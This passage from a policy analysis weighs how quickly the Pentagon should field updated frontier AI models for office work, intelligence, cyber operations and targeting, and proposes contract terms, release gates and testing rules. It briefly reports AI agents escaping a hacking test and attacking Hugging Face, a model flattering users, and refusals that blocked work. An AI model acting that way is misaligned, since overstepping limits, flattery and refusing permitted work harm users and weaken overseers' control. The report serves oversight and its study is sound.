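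Supporters of the levels can answer that the Pentagon should classify a task by where its results end up. That works only if officials can trace the results, and it is unclear whether they can with so many prompts and agents on GenAI.mil alone. If they can't, the lower levels need more testing than Courtney allows. Even so, basing fielding requirements on the consequences of an error seems better than applying either a 30-day rule or a long test to everything, since both would treat an error in a memo the same as an error in a strike.

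### Keeping models out of lethal decisions

A stricter position is that no amount of testing justifies using frontier models to decide whom to attack. The harm is permanent, war produces situations that no tester imagined, and one fault could affect hundreds of strikes before anyone finds it. Keeping a person in charge may not help much if they have no time to think. By Sankar's figures, planners used to spend about four hours of work on each strike, assuming 40-hour weeks. One person planning 1,000 strikes in four hours has an average of 14 seconds for each. Other people may still review the targets, but a headquarters could easily produce targets faster than anyone can check them.

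The military has reduced the staff who might catch mistakes. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon ended a program that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm has shrunk from ten people to one. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says that no rule requires a pause or an independent audit after grave civilian harm. A fault in Maven could have caused harm many times, because the system supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to the same commentary.

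Opponents of a ban reply that people also kill civilians by mistake, often because they are tired or have old maps. A model that compares a target list with recent pictures might detect a playground where the database lists a barracks. A ban broad enough to forbid such checks could lead to more deaths. It would also be hard to say where a lethal decision starts. Sankar describes targeting as a process and denies that AI picks the targets.

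That denial resolves little, because a recommendation can influence the person who decides. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. Even if David Petraeus, the retired general, is right that a person made the final call, that person may have been accepting Maven's recommendation. The report also leaves open what part, if any, a language model played in the recommendation.

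Testers need to find out whether headquarters staff who use a model attack more civilians by mistake than staff who don't. They would have to count mistakes as well as measure the error rate. Suppose a model halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong place but lets a headquarters carry out ten times as many strikes. The headquarters would then make five times as many mistakes. Nobody has published a realistic test of this, so the evidence supports neither a permanent ban nor the present level of use.

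It makes sense to treat proposing a target differently from objecting to one. If a model wrongly objects, the staff lose some time and perhaps an opportunity, but if it wrongly proposes a school, children may die. A model that only objects still carries some risk, because planners may become less careful when it raises no objection. But it can't add a building to the target list, so the military could use one much sooner than a model that proposes targets.

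### Office work, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting

The next table applies these arguments to the main uses. It separates cyber defense from attack because their risks are so different.

| Use | Gain from a newer version | A serious mistake | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Small for each person, large in total | A wrong figure in a contract | Usually |
| Intelligence analysis | Varies with the task | A false claim in a database | Sometimes, if someone traces it |
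| Cyber defense | Can be very large | An agent shuts down a friendly network | Usually, after some disruption |
| Cyber attack | Can be very large | The attack spreads beyond its target | Rarely |
| Targeting | Unknown | A strike on civilians | No |

Advocates of speed are mostly right about office work. Suppose a new version saves each of GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users one extra minute a month. Delaying it by a month would then lose about 21,700 hours, roughly seven times the work needed for the ten-task test. Because the delay can take up more staff time than the testing, a few days of automated checks make more sense than a long trial. The exceptions are payroll, medical records and other work in which one mistake can hurt somebody or be repeated thousands of times.

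The military can field a new model for finding or translating intelligence documents after a short test, because analysts can look at the originals. It should be slower to let a model write conclusions that other people will read without the sources, and the test for that use should include old, contradictory and deliberately misleading documents. If a conclusion can reach a target database, the military should treat that use of the model as targeting, even if the user is an intelligence analyst.

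Cyber defense has the strongest case for fielding models quickly. When a developer releases a model that is much better at breaking into networks, attackers can start using it the same day, though its safeguards may slow them down. Defenders need it at least as soon so they can find their own weak points first. They can begin on a copy of the network, where a misbehaving agent can't do much damage. Testing is also unusually cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, 299 runs would cost about $50,000, and many could run at the same time. A simulated network resembles a real one more closely than a proving ground resembles a war, though the match is still imperfect.

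An attack on a foreign network is much riskier. The code might spread to a hospital, or the other government might take the intrusion as preparation for war. Agents have gone beyond their assigned targets before, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. The military could still use a new model early to look for weaknesses or to practice on copies of the network. Before an agent acts alone on a real foreign network, testers should know how often it goes beyond its target, which they can't infer from a high success rate.

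In targeting, the case for testing first is much stronger than the case for speed. A new version should have to pass tests in which real targeting staff use it at wartime speed, with databases that contain known errors. Those tests will probably take more than 30 days, so targeting staff would often be a version or two behind office workers. They would lose little if the older version does the job almost as well. If the newer version is much better at recognizing schools and hospitals, the military can first use it to raise objections to strikes, while the tests on proposing them continue.

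## Contract and testing rules that would apply the lessons

Targeting staff can stay a version or two behind office workers only if somebody keeps the older version running. With a hosted model, the developer usually decides when to retire a version. Suppose the developer releases a new version every 60 days and retires the old one at the same time. If a realistic operational test takes 90 days, the testers have to start again with each release and never finish.

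If the host keeps the old versions, the same team can finish testing. In this example, each time the testers finish a test, they start on the newest version, and targeting staff use whichever version passed last.

| Test | Version tested | Newest version when the test ends | When staff use the tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0–90 | 1 | 2 | Days 90–180 |
| Days 90–180 | 2 | 4 | Days 180–270 |
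| Days 180–270 | 4 | 5 | Days 270–360 |

Staff are one to three versions behind the latest release. Version 2 comes out on day 60 and staff rely on it until day 270, so the host must keep it available for 210 days. If the contract guaranteed each version for only the 90 days of its test, staff would have no approved model on the day the test ended.

### Rights to put in the contract

The Pentagon often doesn't negotiate for such guarantees. Courtney notes that many AI contracts are for commercial items, and that the government tends to accept the seller's standard license for these.

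The White House budget office's April 2025 memo on buying AI, M-25-22, already offers better terms. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, report that it supports contract terms for continued testing, independent evaluation, control of updates and reverting to an earlier version, as well as performance standards that a new version must meet before deployment. But the memo exempts national security systems, so the Pentagon would have to adopt these terms voluntarily for much of its work.

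The table matches six contract terms to failures that they might have prevented or limited.

| Term | Failure it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version | Grok's antisemitic posts, which xAI blamed on a change to the software around the model | The buyer keeps that version's faults too |
| Notice before any change | Test reports that describe a system no longer in use | The developer must share its plans or delay a release |
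| A right to keep or restore the old version | Operational tests that never finish, and GPT-4o's flattery | Computers reserved for an old model |
| Shared cost of rework | Updates that break software built around the model | A higher price |
| Access for testers | Faults that appear only in the buyer's own work, such as the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Time and some security risk for the developer |
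| A second supplier | The nearly seven months it took to replace Claude | Up to twice as much testing |

A fixed-version clause has to cover everything that affects the answers, including the host's standing instructions, filters and tools. Courtney proposes an "AI bill of materials" to accompany each model, listing its training data, borrowed components, software, security test results and usage rights. That would help an investigator trace a fault, but it doesn't mention standing instructions or filters. If xAI's explanation was correct, such a list could have stayed the same on the night Grok's behavior changed.

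The right to keep an old version would cost much less if it covered only dangerous uses. A host would have to run the old model for only a few thousand analysts and planners, not all 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil. The right matters less for copies on classified networks if the developer can't access a model once the military has deployed it, as Anthropic says is true of Claude. But the military still needs a license that lasts as long as the tests require.

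The nearest precedent for sharing the cost of rework is the F-35 contract, under which Lockheed and the government split the cost of known retrofits. An AI developer could likewise pay half the cost of repairing large systems, such as Maven, after an update breaks them. Charging the developer the full cost would be unfair, since some software breaks only because its owners adjusted it too closely to one version of the model. The two sides would also need to agree on a set of retests in advance, or they would argue over whether the update had broken anything. For a small agent on GenAI.mil, settling the claim would probably cost more than fixing the agent.

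The government has already accepted the case for several suppliers. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. Besides a contract with a second company, the military needs a backup model that has passed the same tests as the main one and staff who have practiced switching to it. A yearly exercise in which a headquarters works for a week on the backup would reveal which connected systems fail, though work would be slower that week.

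### Who would test, and how

The Pentagon can't use these rights without tests it can repeat cheaply. In 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies to propose a shared evaluation system called Mystic Depot. *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* (Jamison, 2026) describes its two parts. One is an evaluation harness, software that connects to any model, gives it tasks and reports the scores. The other is a method for writing government benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work.

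Benchmark writers would start from a mission, break it into tasks testers can measure, and build realistic scenarios with clear scoring. The benchmarks have to be hard to game and easy to revise as models improve. They should also measure whether people and a model working together do better than either alone.

Mystic Depot would address both the services' duplicate testing and buyers' heavy reliance on benchmarks that developers chose or may have trained on. With three suppliers, the Pentagon could also use a common harness to run the same test on each new version without rebuilding it. Companies had until March 24 to respond, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a winner or a price. Building the harness will probably be easier than maintaining the tests, because experts will have to keep writing new secret questions.

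*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, would require vendors to take part in benchmarks before winning a contract. A Pentagon team would attack each model using classified knowledge of real threats. Tests would continue after fielding, and the results would go into a central repository so that officials could compare versions of a model.

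The additional $10 million requested in the memo would double the existing budget. The increase is less than 0.1 percent of the $13.4 billion that Lugo and Davis give for the Pentagon's autonomy and AI portfolio in fiscal 2026. It would pay for many automated tests but probably few exercises with real staff.

FAS admits that experts don't agree on how often to retest a fielded model. If a model changes every month or two, it makes more sense to retest it whenever the version, its instructions or its tools change than on a fixed schedule. Even an unchanged version needs an occasional retest, though, because the world changes, and a model that was reliable last year may be wrong about this year's maps and enemy tactics.

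Automated benchmarks don't test how people use a model's answers. An operational test would have real analysts or planners do the same work with the new version of the model, with the old version and with no model. Testers would plant errors in the databases and count how many reached the final decision. FAS cites an earlier experiment with AI fighter pilots, in which human test pilots often took over too soon because they distrusted the AI's unfamiliar tactics. In a headquarters, people may instead trust the AI too much.

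The main burden of these tests is that they take experienced people away from their jobs. If 40 targeting staff spend two 40-hour weeks on a test, the military loses 3,200 hours of their work, and it may have few such people to spare during a war. The buyer should therefore save these tests for uses where a mistake could kill someone or corrupt a database that others rely on.

Monitoring after release addresses a different failure, in which people see a warning but don't act on it. A test aircraft had a hydraulic failure ten months before a similar one, together with a software fault, killed four Marines in a V-22. The Pentagon's AI test manual already requires programs to have processes "in place to detect, track, and respond to deviations in performance", as Courtney quotes it. Courtney would add automatic monitoring, quarterly joint reviews of the Pentagon's priority AI projects and a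 yearly update of the safety argument for every fielded system. Quarterly reviews would be too slow to catch bad monthly updates, so automatic monitoring would have to catch most of them. It also produces false alarms, which somebody has to investigate.

Government testers can sometimes start before a model's release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Early testing could find faults before customers do, and the Pentagon could use the results before its 30-day target period begins.

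But the center looks mainly for broad dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a model that passes may still misread a logistics report. The developer may also change the model afterward, as OpenAI did when it tightened GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards after the British government's tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the center, started another evaluation program in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), but somebody would still have to write questions about military work.

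Congress may strengthen the center's role. Senate bill S. 3952 has one section on the center and another on AI testbeds (text on GovInfo). In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers were criticizing the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Secrecy may keep useful details from attackers, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the measures include adequate tests.

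### A release gate for a monthly update

A release gate is a set of checks that a new version must pass before more people may use it. The example below is a hypothetical gate for a model on GenAI.mil that the developer updates every 30 days. The schedule is invented, but its first step takes 72 hours, the time Courtney proposes for certifying office tools.

| Days after release | What happens | Who can use the new version |
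|---|---|---|
| 0 | The host adds the new version but leaves the old one as the default | Testers |
| 1–3 | Computers rerun stored tests and look for security flaws | Testers |
| 4–17 | Graders check a sample of answers, and users report faults | 1 percent of users, about 13,000 people, for office work |
| 18 | An official who isn't responsible for the schedule approves or rejects the version | If approved, everyone doing office work |
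| 90 or later | Every third version finishes an operational test | If it passes, intelligence and targeting staff |

Before the first step, officials should write down which results would stop the release. Otherwise they may decide that a disappointing score is good enough. Expert testers should also be able to stop the release even if the scores look fine. The scores looked fine for the version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

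The limited release needs graders because users won't report enough bad answers. At the platform's early rate of use, 13,000 people would send roughly 18,000 to 85,000 prompts in two weeks. If a fault affects one answer in 1,000 and users report one in 20 of those answers, the Pentagon would receive about one to four reports, which it could easily miss among unrelated complaints.

Graders who checked 1,000 randomly chosen answers would have a 63 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in 1,000, and a 99 percent chance of seeing one that affects one in 200. At five minutes per answer, the work would take about 83 hours. The people who asked the questions shouldn't grade the answers, since users may like a fault such as flattery.

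Office workers would get each version after 18 days, well inside the Pentagon's target. Intelligence and targeting staff would get a version that was three months old and use it until it was six months old. This delay is the gate's largest drawback. If the buyer doubled the testing team, shortening each test would help more than running a second long one, provided that the testers can divide the work. With half the team on each of two separate 90-day tests, starting 45 days apart, the oldest version in use would still be about five months old. With the whole team on one test, finished in 45 days, it would be three and a half months old.

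The gate also needs an exception for urgent security fixes, because leaving a known vulnerability unpatched for 18 days could be worse than accepting a version that hasn't been fully tested. The official could release the fix after the automatic tests, record the reason and set a date for finishing the remaining steps, since never finishing them would amount to ordinary concurrency.

### Gaps in the software pathway's documents

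A program office building such a gate would find little help in the Pentagon's main instructions. Lugo and Davis examined the software acquisition pathway by following two imaginary programs through its planning phase. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, and the other was ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each, they checked whether the documents specified clearly enough what the program office had to write, decide and review.

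The documents were generally adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting system, only one of the five areas had explicit guidance.

| Area | Guidance for the AI program | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents |
| Data | Partial | Standards for recording where training data came from and how people labeled it |
| Security and tracing | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, weights, software and settings |
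| Support after fielding | Partial | Rules for when worse performance requires retraining or new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A point at which someone must check that people can override the system |

The gap in support after fielding matters most for a model that changes. An office could treat a new model as a routine software update and skip the checks it needs. Because of the gap in tracing, the office may also have no record of the old settings and be unable to restore them. Lugo and Davis recommend a branch of the software pathway for AI, with required plans for monitoring, retraining, rollback and reapproval.

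The evidence for this recommendation is limited because one person made all the ratings, both programs were fictional, and the study stopped before either program would have released software. The evidence also applies less well to a subscription service like GenAI.mil. GAO found only three weapon programs on the software pathway, so better documents would at first help very few. Still, the recommendation would take little work to carry out, since most of the needed advice exists and someone mainly has to move it to where program managers will see it.

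Britain has done more to put its rules in one place. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published a mandatory directive on AI, JSP 936, which applies throughout a system's life and requires defense organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for compliance. This makes the rules easier for program managers to find and makes it clearer who is accountable. But the directive is the ministry's own policy, so ministers can change it without Parliament. Clear rules also don't guarantee that anyone will act on a warning, as the Ajax injuries showed.

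### What Congress has required and proposed

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered a team from across the Pentagon to produce by June 2027 a common framework for assessing AI models. The Pentagon must finish assessing its major AI systems by January 2028, about two years after the act became law. A developer that releases a version every 60 days would release about 12 in those two years.

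Basumallik and colleagues point out that the act counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. That cutoff saves work, but it ignores how dangerous a system is. A tool that 40 people use to choose targets would fall below it, while a widely used chatbot for travel forms would meet it. The act also lets the Pentagon set the required level of performance. Congress had some reason for this, since a standard written into law could soon be out of date, but the Pentagon could now comply with a framework that every model passes.

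Another provision requires the Pentagon to set security standards for AI contractors and to weigh how much the standards reduce risk against how much they slow development. A third requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving its policy on autonomous weapons and explain why. Congress could require the same notice whenever officials skip a test for a model used in targeting. Officials would have to write little more than a few pages, and Congress would know about each skipped test.

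The fiscal 2027 act may go further. A House subcommittee's text from May 2026 would create a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would also require the Pentagon to update its policy on AI that influences the use of force, with rules for testing, human involvement and "rapid revalidation", according to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Of these measures, rapid revalidation best suits models that keep changing, but its value will depend on how much testing the Pentagon decides to require for it.

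By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Industry groups were still asking for additions in early November (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Congress was still working on the act, so the subcommittee's provisions could change or be dropped.

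In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, explains its main requirements. The secretary of defense would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to:

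- describe their security measures and who has access to their models' weights
- disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own without being asked
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them
- report serious weaknesses or worrying behavior in a model within seven days of finding that the problem is material

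Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks focused more on spies and insiders who might steal American technology. The bill fits Banks's concern better, because it would give the Pentagon a lot of information about a company's security but wouldn't require anyone to test a model on military work.

Its reporting rules would still be useful. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a rule like this could have required the company to tell the Pentagon within days. But the seven days start only when a company decides that a problem is material, so deciding slowly gives it longer to report. The 90-day certification could also span three monthly versions. Requiring notice of each new version would fill that gap without much more paperwork.

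The $100 million threshold spares small companies the expense of complying, but a small company's model can do as much harm in a targeting system. Congress could set the threshold by use as well as by price.

The bill was still a proposal in October, and Congress doesn't appear to have acted on it since. In June, Jackson (2026) had proposed a milder measure in the House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would add security guidance for AI contractors to the defense act, with no reporting duties or dollar threshold. The guidance would be expressly voluntary, which would make the amendment easier to pass but also make the guidance easier for contractors to ignore.

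### Delay, refusal and empty tests

Advocates of speed can fairly object that even the office part of the gate delays useful updates. If a new version saves each of 1.3 million users a minute a month, an 18-day delay loses about 13,000 hours per update, far more than the 83 hours spent on grading. A fault that wasted ten minutes for each of 6 percent of users would lose as much time. Most updates probably won't have a fault that bad, so the Pentagon should shorten the limited release if several versions pass without trouble.

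A testing board can also become a bottleneck. Courtney suggests strict deadlines, and would return authority to the individual services if a joint board missed them during its first 18 months. Deadlines work well for office tools, but for dangerous uses they could push testers to approve a version because time had run out. If testers miss a deadline for a dangerous use, the old version should stay in place.

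Developers may refuse the terms. Keeping old models running ties up computers needed for new ones, and giving testers deep access could expose trade secrets. Courtney expects friction over data rights and transparency, and thinks a proposed clause letting every military service use and test a model would narrow the choice of vendors. The Pentagon has the most leverage before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier. Once a model is inside Maven, the developer knows that replacing it would take months.

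If no leading developer accepts the strict terms, the Pentagon could drop them for office work and insist on them only where mistakes are dangerous. It could also run a model with published weights on its own computers for those uses. That model might be less capable, but testers could finish their work on it without asking anyone's permission.

The hardest objection to answer is that testing may become a formality. Basumallik and colleagues have the same worry about the Pentagon's new steering committee on advanced AI, which has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before it has to report to Congress. A release gate could also become a formality if the people running it learn that their superiors expect every version to pass.

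Outsiders couldn't tell whether the tests before each release work just from how many updates pass. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault. There would still be a 29 percent chance that all 24 monthly updates in two years were sound, so even tests that catch every serious fault could end up passing every update. A better check is to occasionally submit a version with a known fault without telling the testers. If they approve it, the tests aren't working, and officials can find out why before a real fault gets through. The Pentagon would have to run this trial away from real users, and the official who arranges it shouldn't report to the people whose schedule depends on passing the tests.
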